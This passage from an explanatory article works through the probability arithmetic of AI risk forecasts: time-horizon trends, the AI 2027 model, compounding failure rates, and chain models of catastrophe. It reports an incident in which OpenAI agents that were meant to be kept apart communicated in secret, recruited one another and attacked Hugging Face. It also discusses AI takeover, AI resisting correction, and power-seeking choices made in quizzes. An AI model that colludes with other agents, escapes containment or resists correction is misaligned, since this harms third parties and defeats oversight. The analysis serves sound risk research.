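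METR found that a steady exponential fitted the trend for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejects curves that level off, because it sees no sign of a slowdown and because fitting such a curve to only its early, rising part can give almost any ceiling. The exponential's better fit is good evidence that the trend wasn't accelerating strongly over those six years, but it doesn't rule out an acceleration that starts later, for instance when AI systems begin to do a large share of AI research.

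### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. One of the models behind its dates was a Monte Carlo simulation that extrapolated METR's horizons. In many runs, each doubling of the horizon took about 10% less time than the last.

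*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the blogger titotal, objected that the accelerating curve shoots up to infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts, and that the forecasters had given too little reason for choosing it. How capable AI is today ought to matter a great deal, but it had little influence on the answer.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticism and changed the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration. People can work on a project for as long as it takes. If AI systems will one day match them at tasks of every length, their horizon must become infinite at some date, which cannot happen under steady exponential growth. Each doubling of task length may also require fewer new skills than the last, since someone who can run a two-month project probably has most of the skills needed to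 run a four-month one.

Both arguments are reasonable, and they show that the curve should bend upwards eventually if AI comes to match people at everything, but not that it is already bending or that the shortening is 10%. titotal's objection still holds, because the dates came from those two assumptions.

The AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model in December 2025. It put full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because the project assumed AI would speed up AI research less before that point. In November 2026 the mood shifted back toward earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing that the intelligence explosion seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks this goes a little too far. Unlike the AI Futures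 Project, he puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 a little below 50%.

### What the Anthropic figures add

The new evidence behind these forecasts was a METR report of 5 November on research inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks with the company's data. Their main result, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

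Outsiders can't check that 80% figure, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence for it from the public version. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic considered the material proprietary and useful to competitors. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about the pace is therefore much better supported than its finding about the cause.

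Even if METR is right about both, a rise to 1.9 times the old pace shortens the doubling time only once. If horizons follow benchmark scores, METR's long-run doubling time falls from 196 days to 103, and the time it takes the horizon to grow from 12 hours to a working month falls from 24 months to 13. The horizon then grows exponentially at the new, constant rate. For growth to keep accelerating, faster progress has to keep shortening the doubling time. Rodriguez describes how this could happen. A better model would do more of the research, so its successor would arrive sooner and do even more.

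### The feedback parameter r

Economists and AI forecasters describe the strength of this loop with a number called r, which is how many times software capability doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles once. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per day.

Take r = 1. Each doubling of software then needs a doubling of all past research, so it needs twice as much new research as the previous one. But the AI researchers are also twice as productive, so the doubling takes the same time as before. For other values of r, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last, and a workforce twice as productive carries it out. The time it takes is therefore the previous doubling time multiplied by

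2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

With r = 1.2 the multiplier is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates without limit. This is close to the reduction in the AI 2027 model. With r = 0.8 the multiplier is 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer and progress slows down, even though AI does all the work and keeps improving.

Some of the best-known estimates of r come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025), which uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a central value of 1.2. The next table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement in software, would take if the first took a year.

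| r | Each doubling time, as a multiple of the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 17,900 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |

The figure of 17,900 years means only that a loop this weak contributes almost nothing by itself. It isn't a forecast, because companies would add chips and people, and progress would continue at the pace those allow. With a range this wide, we can't tell from the formula whether the loop matters at all. The central estimate is just above the value that separates acceleration from slowdown, so a modest error could mean the true value is below it.

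That dividing line deserves less attention than it gets, however. Ten doublings take 11.9 years at r = 0.95 and 8.7 years at r = 1.05. Growth slows forever in the first case and becomes infinite in the second, but people living through the first decade might struggle to tell which case they were in. The difference between 1.05 and 3.6 matters much more in practice, although both values count as an "explosion".

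The result also depends on which technology the loop runs through. In the growth formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse apply to technology as a whole, the matching value of r is λ / β, or 0.75 / 2.4 = 0.31, so a loop that had to improve all technology at that rate would slow down quickly. The case for a runaway loop rests on software, where improvements are quick to test and cost nothing to copy. Even there, r can't stay constant forever. It should fall as programs approach the best that a given set of chips can run, and it would be lower from the start if research needs large experiments as well as ideas. The infinite horizon is an artefact of holding r constant, and a more realistic curve rises steeply for a while and then flattens.

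### Horizons on real research tasks

Naam objects to the inputs of all these calculations. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas real research is messier. AI companies have begun to publish how their models do on real research. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters project from capability scores are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

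A factor of 33 is five doublings in the crossing-time formula. If real-world horizons doubled every 89 days, they would be 15 months behind the projection, which would delay the result but hardly refute it. Naam concedes this, noting that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. Part of the gap also comes from how METR defines task length, which is the time a skilled newcomer would need. An expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

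His second claim is more serious because it concerns the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the gap will widen and the projected date will keep getting later.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so by that comparison the horizon more than doubled in seven months. Drawing METR's type of curve through each month's two points (with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours) gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five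 months, which falls between METR's 131 and 196 days. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October.

A curve fitted to two points is crude, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Even so, the 50% and 80% trends seem to diverge on real research, whereas METR found them similar on its own tasks. Agents are completing more of the long jobs without becoming much more reliable on the short ones. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is consistent with this, with success at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. A doubling time of about five months can reasonably be used to forecast when AI could finish half of some long research tasks. Forecasting when a laboratory could leave the work unsupervised requires the 80% horizon or a stricter one, and the 80% horizon's doubling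 time is closer to a year and a half on these figures.

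## Adding up small failure rates over many uses and years

A laboratory that leaves AI agents unsupervised relies on them thousands of times, so even a low failure rate can matter. Suppose each use goes wrong with probability p, regardless of what happens in the others. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, all n uses go well with probability (1 − p)^n, and therefore

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

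When n × p is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is close to n × p. A failure rate of one in 10,000 over 100 uses gives a 0.995% chance, compared with 1% from simple multiplication. The shortcut is always too high because it counts a case with two failures twice. When n × p is 0.5, the true chance is 39%. At 1 it is 63%, and at 2 it is 86%, where the shortcut gives an impossible 200%. The product n × p is still correct as the expected number of failures. In the invented agent example, ten failures were expected a year. If failures are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000.

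### LeCun's argument about long answers

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this formula in 2023 to argue against large language models, which write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun accepted that training could make e smaller, but thought no model of this kind could eliminate the problem. He made the same case at New York University in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors".

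In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) uses the formula to calculate that the chance of a fully correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens if the error rate per token, e, is 1%, and after about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text, if e is 0.1%.

Miranda accepts the algebra but points out three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model can never recover from an error. The last is the least plausible for current systems, which run their code, detect failures and try again. Suppose a model goes off track at 1% of steps and, while off track, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step. In the long run it is on track 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91% of the time, however long the task is. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is 1 in 23,000.

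LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. Majumdar's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) keeps part of LeCun's conclusion. It argues that writing token by token lowers the best achievable reliability, but at a rate that depends on how the tokens are correlated.

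In a rough test, a single constant error rate doesn't fit OpenAI's figures for agents on research tasks. If the error rate were constant and the agents never recovered from errors, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. The agents' 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October would then imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual figure was 35%. For March, the same calculation gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Recovery from errors could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks, which would also make the average success rate fall more slowly.

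METR's time horizons also grew about 140-fold between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6, models released less than two years apart. If the number of steps grows in proportion to task length, LeCun's formula fits this growth only if e fell by the same factor. That is mathematically possible, so the results don't disprove the formula, but they show that it was a poor guide to how long a task these models could complete.

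### Hazards that last and hazards that fall

Human extinction is irreversible, so the formula suits it better in that respect. The weak point here is the assumption of a constant rate. If the hazard is 1% every year, the chance of catastrophe over a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is 9.5%.

For a hazard that changes, one multiplies the chances of getting through each year. When the yearly hazards are small, the result is very close to the one that Growiec and Prettner (2026) use in *The Economics of p(doom)* for continuous time:

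chance of catastrophe by year t ≈ 1 − e^−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_t)

Here h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ the hazard in the second, and so on, and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the sum of the hazards. If the hazard stays at h every year, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually, after an average wait of 1/h years, or 100 years for a hazard of 1%. But if the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, the sum never exceeds 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe over all future time is about 18%.

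| Yearly hazard | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | 99.996% | certain |
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 63% | certain |
| 1%, falling by 1% a year | 47% | 63% | 63% |
| 1%, falling by 5% a year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5.1% | 7.2% | certain |

Four of these rows start with the same hazard, so even someone who knew this year's risk exactly could say almost nothing about the long-run risk. A decade of experience wouldn't help much either, because the chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is 9.6% if the hazard stays at 1% and 7.7% if it falls by 5% a year.

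In the last row, the hazard each year is 1% divided by the number of the year, which gives 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on. These hazards add up to infinity, so catastrophe is certain eventually, but they add up so slowly that its chance doesn't reach one half for about 10^30 years. An argument that disaster must happen eventually is therefore of little practical interest unless it also gives some idea of when.

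### The argument that oversight must be nearly perfect

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that small risks of failure add up over time, so humanity is unlikely to survive for a few thousand years through oversight alone. Oversight, one of their four routes to survival, means reliably detecting and disabling AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

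Cappelen and colleagues argue that the required standard of safety is extremely high because every safety measure has parts that can fail. A human supervisor may miss a warning, and a shutdown switch may not work. Each leaves a small risk, and these risks accumulate over many systems and thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. AI systems also keep getting more powerful, so safeguards that work for one generation may not work for the next.

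A 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years requires an annual risk of disaster of no more than about 1 in 28,000, if that risk is constant. If 100 AI systems could each cause the disaster independently, each one's risk must stay below about 1 in 2.8 million a year, which is too low for anyone to establish by watching for accidents.

Better AI can also improve safety. If safeguards improve faster than the danger grows, the hazard falls, and the total risk can stay small forever. Cappelen and colleagues respond that safety and danger won't advance in step. Now and then, they argue, a new capability will arrive before anyone has a safeguard for it, and over a long enough time these dangerous periods will add up to a high probability of destruction, even if there is almost no risk between them.

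The total risk from repeated dangerous periods depends on how dangerous the later ones are. Suppose one occurs every century, each with a 2% chance of destruction. Over 3,000 years the total is 45%. But if each period is half as dangerous as the one before, the total is 3.9%, and further periods add almost nothing. For fluctuating risk to add up to a high total, the later periods must therefore stay dangerous.

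Cappelen and colleagues do give a reason to expect this. They argue that as long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and developers will be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power. The argument depends more on this claim about people and competition than on the arithmetic.

Some economists instead expect people to spend more on safety as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner describe a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which consumption raises the extinction hazard and safety spending lowers it. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more reason to pay for survival, so the hazard first rises and then falls. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the share of output it consumes falls towards zero fast enough. This is a demanding condition, although total consumption could still grow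 if output grows faster than the share shrinks. The model also assumes that society can choose its safety spending collectively, and Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent the shift towards safety. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether anyone can restrain competing developers for long enough than about how risk accumulates.

Treating years as independent also exaggerates the long-run risk if we may be wrong about how dangerous AI is, because all the years share that error. Suppose we think the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The average is 0.505%, and repeating that average for 1,000 years gives a 99.4% chance of catastrophe. The correct calculation finds the chance of catastrophe under each hazard separately, 99.996% and 9.5%, and then averages them, which gives 55%. A century without disaster would also be evidence for the lower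 hazard, raising its probability from 50% to 73%.

### When many agents fail together

The same issue arises when many systems run at the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing today. If they fail independently, at least one failure is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. If they fail only through a shared flaw that makes them all fail together, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of 1,000. The expected number is still ten, because expected numbers add up whether or not the failures are linked.

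Real systems probably fall in between. In the middle column below, a faulty update or other shared cause raises every agent's failure rate from 0.2% to 40% on 2% of days.

| 1,000 agents, each failing 1% of the time on average | Independent | Shared cause on some days | Fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a day | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 87% | 1% |
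| Chance of 100 or more failures | practically zero | 2% | 1% |

Correlation between failures lowers the risk if a single failure would be a catastrophe, because it makes a day without any failures much more likely. But it raises the risk if disaster requires hundreds of agents to fail at once, since independent failures would almost never produce that. An author who uses a formula that assumes independent failures should therefore say which kind of disaster they have in mind.

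In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents failed together during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

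The 700 failures were somewhere between about 1% and 4% of all the agents launched. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%, but that isn't the overall failure rate, because the 1,200 were only the agents that had already joined the board, usually after OpenAI had given them an accidentally impossible task. The count also doesn't prove that the failures were linked, since 35,000 agents, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, would also produce about 700 failures.

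The way the agents came to take part is better evidence that their failures were linked. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The agents also reached some goals together that they couldn't have reached alone. The failures were thus linked in at least two ways. Many agents had the same kind of broken task, and once some had started to cheat, they recruited others.

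Recruitment is a particular problem for small risk calculations because it makes the failure rate depend on the number of agents. A rate measured by testing agents one at a time would no longer apply when thousands run side by side and find a way to communicate. In the invented agent example, doubling the number of runs doubled the number of incidents. With recruitment, it could more than double the number of failing agents, although the public might see one large incident instead of 700 small ones. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that failures can't safely be assumed to be independent.

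### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

Even without any coordination, different requests carry very different risks. If request i has a probability p_i of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

Suppose one request in 100,000 has an 80% chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none. A test of 1,000 requests has only about a 1% chance of including one of the bad ones, so it will almost certainly produce no harmful answers. A deployment with 100,000 requests has a 55% chance of at least one harmful answer.

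Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They then measured how likely Anthropic's models were to give a particular harmful answer to each request. Even when models nearly always refuse a request, there is usually a small probability that they will give the harmful answer, so a test can provide information before they actually do.

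The method uses the ten most dangerous requests in a test set of 100 to 1,000. The researchers convert each request's failure probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests, where they can compare the forecast with the measured result.

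Their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, had an average error of a factor of 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. This matters because an underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

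Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single request is likely to produce one, because the small probabilities add up. With a test set of 1,000 requests, estimates of this chance were off by an average factor of 20.

In a more realistic but smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. They also gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the harmful option were off by five percentage points on average. But the researchers acknowledge that a model that picks a harmful option in a quiz may not act that way in real work.

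The method is better than assuming that a model is safe because it passed a test. Its main limit is scale. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They think the line would extend that far, but nobody has checked. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, whereas real requests change over time as attackers try new ones after the first fail and companies put models to new uses.

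A model's failure rate depends on the mix of requests it receives. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. They find the prompts that produce the worst tenth of responses, search near those for the worst tenth again, and repeat. Three stages reach a behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. This can take as few as 200 runs of the model. When they applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, the estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They therefore recommend using their figures to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

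## Multiplying a chain of probabilities

The staged search for rare behaviours multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.1 because each stage looks only among the worst tenth of the responses from the stage before. Arguments about AI catastrophe multiply in the same way, but their stages are events that haven't happened yet, so somebody has to guess the numbers. If a disaster needs A, B and C, its probability is

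P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given that". This formula is the chain rule, and it holds exactly for any three events. The usual mistake is to enter P(B) or P(C) without the condition.

Cappelen and colleagues use the example of a castaway whom either of two companies could save by sending a boat. To work out her chances, she needs to know how likely company 2 is to send a boat if company 1 doesn't. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each company fails her 20% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, she is stranded with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But suppose half of each company's failures come from storms that keep both boats in port. Company 2 then fails in 56% of the cases where company 1 has failed, and her chance of being stranded is 0.2 × 0.56, or 11%, which is almost three times as high even though each company is as reliable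 as before.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% comes from a chain of six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using models of the world that are reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would achieve.

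| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Chance that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
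| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with very large effects (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Under premise 3, safe systems may be possible, but they are much harder to build than unsafe ones that somebody might want to use. Premise 6 is a separate step because an existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Carlsmith doesn't assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

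Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 is the chance that humanity loses power if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Without that condition, the chance as of 2021 is only 5.4%, assuming that each premise can be true only if the earlier ones are. Someone who overlooked the conditions and multiplied the figures in the last column would get about 1 in 38,000, because that calculation counts the doubt about premise 1 six times, premise 2 five times, and so on.

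The intermediate results in a chain are also useful. On these numbers, there is a 13.5% chance that AI systems seek power and do around a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. That is more than two and a half times the final 5%, and would alone alarm most governments. The table also shows where Carlsmith expected things to go right. The chain has a 35% chance of breaking at premise 1 and a 31% chance at premise 3, compared with 29% for the other four premises together. A reader who thinks 5% is far too low or far too high would probably do best to examine those two premises first.

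In a one-line note of May 2022, Carlsmith moved above 10% without giving a reason or new values for the premises, but arithmetic limits what could have changed. Raising either premise 1 or premise 4 to certainty gives only 7.9%, and premises 2 and 6 have even less room to rise. Only the two premises at 40% could bring the total to 10% alone, and either would have to rise to 78%. Much smaller increases in the first five premises, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%, also give 10% with premise 6 left at 95%.

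In a later essay, Carlsmith describes people who weren't worried about AI risk becoming much more worried when a model like GPT-4 comes out. He thinks this can make sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so much so soon. Faster progress is also an obvious possible explanation for his own revision, but raising the probability of premise 1 alone would not have taken his estimate past 10%. If advanced AI arrives earlier, premise 3 might also become more likely, since researchers would have less time to learn how to build safe systems.

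### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues build their chain from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research that would get it there. If both fail, the remaining hopes are *alignment*, where the goals of extremely powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity, and *oversight*, the route whose long-run reliability the three philosophers doubt. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail:

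P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Each s is the chance that a layer works, given that the layers before it have failed. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They hope this approach will shift the burden of proof. Stories about AI destroying the world sound speculative, but people who expect survival also rely on a story about the future, which they may never have examined.

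They work out the result for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

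"Destroyed" includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of human autonomy, and the period covered is a few thousand years. The moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% are therefore probabilities of different events, although the numbers are close.

The strong optimist expects each layer to fail 10% of the time and the pessimist 90%, a ninefold difference. Over four layers, their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Cappelen and his colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist puts the chance of *survival* 6,561 times higher. The pessimist's chance of survival is already 34%, and the optimist's is 99.99%, about 2.9 times as high. The difference in survival is probably more informative for someone planning for the future, but the difference in destruction, between 0.01% and 65.6%, matters more to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing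 the disaster.

They make a similar slip with the hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of success. They put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is correct (0.95⁴), but the lower one should be 32% (0.75⁴). A risk of 24% would need a 30% chance of success for each layer. Both slips are in the preprint and in the full text on the journal's website, and neither affects the results in the table. The table's caption, however, multiplies the chances of success instead of the chances of failure, which would swap the optimist's result with the pessimist's.

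The conditions are easy to forget here too, especially for oversight. Suppose someone enters 70% because they think people could probably keep powerful AI under control. The correct input is the chance of keeping control when alignment has already failed, and the philosophers point out that the conflicts between humans and AI that make alignment hard also make oversight hard. If that chance is 40%, oversight fails 60% of the time instead of 30%, and the final result doubles.

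### A tree with two routes to disaster

Growiec and Prettner use a decision tree with four inputs. The first, p₁, is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. Transformative AI here means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The second, p₂, is the probability that it then takes over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. The AI need not be hostile for this to happen, since firms and governments might hand over decisions one at a time to keep up with competitors.

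With probability p₃ the goals of the AI in charge conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, so that nobody can correct its goals when a flaw appears later. The two economists give the example of pollution from the AI's operations whose dangers only become apparent over time, by which point the AI resists any change. The formula adds the two routes together:

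P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting, because the delayed route is open only if the AI's goals were good to begin with. With all inputs at 0.5, the routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Leaving out the factor would give 25%. The formula is equivalent to p₁ × p₂ × [1 − (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)]. The model is partly conjunctive and partly disjunctive, because doom requires both arrival and takeover, and then either of the two failures.

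The economists then fill in the tree in nine ways, each meant to match an opinion that somebody has stated publicly.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | P(doom) | Opinion it is meant to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 95% |
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | Dan Hendrycks, over 80% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | Daniel Kokotajlo, 70% |
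| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | Geoffrey Hinton, 50% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | Dario Amodei, 10–25% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | Yoshua Bengio, 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | Elon Musk, 10–20% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | "Superforecasters", 0.38% |
| Nobody chooses to build a hostile AI | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | Yann LeCun, under 0.01% |

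The last two columns match closely because the economists chose inputs that would produce totals people had already announced. They knew of no study that had asked experts for the four inputs. The match is therefore not evidence for the model or for any of the opinions. The economists describe the values as "our numerical illustrations only" and ask readers not to attribute them to the people in the table. Anyone copying the table could easily leave out this warning. The table does not show, for instance, that Hinton puts the chance of misalignment at 40%.

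### One total, several sets of reasons

The economists could have chosen many other combinations of the four inputs that give the same total. The inputs behind the 0.38% in the table describe somebody who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving and is confident that people would keep it under control. But p₁ = 0.01 with the other three inputs at 0.5 also gives 0.38%, and this describes somebody who thinks such AI would be extremely dangerous but doesn't expect it to arrive. Both would give the same answer in a survey today. If transformative AI did arrive, though, the first would put the risk at 1.9% and the second at 37.5%.

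Growiec and Prettner also point out that a total close to 20% can come from complete agnosticism or from a belief that transformative AI is inevitable and humanity has some chance of controlling it. Scenarios with similar totals also differ in their good outcomes. They use the word "cornucopia" only for a world where AI takes over with good goals that stay good. P(doom) is between 15% and 20% in three of their scenarios, but the probability of cornucopia is 6% in the agnostic one, 10.5% in the one named after Amodei's essay, and 65% in the one named after Musk's chatbot. This difference matters when they compare human welfare across scenarios, because a 15% risk is easier to defend if the alternative is likely to be wonderful.

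Someone who quotes only a single P(doom) therefore leaves out most of what we would want to know, such as which news should change their mind and which kind of safety work they should support.

### Changing one input at a time

The table gives a sensitivity analysis of the agnostic scenario. It shows how the 19% result changes when one input moves from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 and the others stay fixed.

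| Input changed | At 0.3 | At 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁, transformative AI arrives | 11% | 26% |
| p₂, AI takes over | 11% | 26% |
| p₃, its goals are bad from the start | 16% | 21% |
| p₄, nobody can correct its goals later | 16% | 21% |
| All four together | 4.6% | 44.6% |

As in a pure product, equal percentage changes in p₁ and p₂ have equal effects, because each multiplies the rest of the formula. But p₃ and p₄ are the probabilities of two routes to the same outcome, so if one route becomes less likely, the outcome can still happen through the other. Even if researchers ensured that the AI had good goals at the start (p₃ = 0), the risk would fall only from 19% to 12.5%.

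The result that alignment matters less than arrival depends on p₄ being 0.5. If p₄ is 0.1, moving p₃ between 0.3 and 0.7 varies the risk between 9% and 18%, and moving p₁ over the same range varies it between 8% and 19%, so the two are almost equally important. A sensitivity analysis describes only the area around its starting point, so anyone who starts from different inputs needs to redo it.

Authors leave out the bottom row most often. No single input changes the result by much more than a factor of two, but all four together change it almost tenfold, from 4.6% to 44.6%. Adding up the separate effects would not give these figures, since the four reductions total 20 percentage points, which would leave a probability of −1.25%. All four inputs could be wrong in the same direction, because one person's guesses can easily share a bias, as they can in a Fermi estimate.

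### From moderate inputs to a serious risk

Although the totals vary so much, Cappelen and his colleagues think their model supports a significant chance of destruction, "say at least 5%". They also think one doesn't have to be a pessimist to reach that figure.

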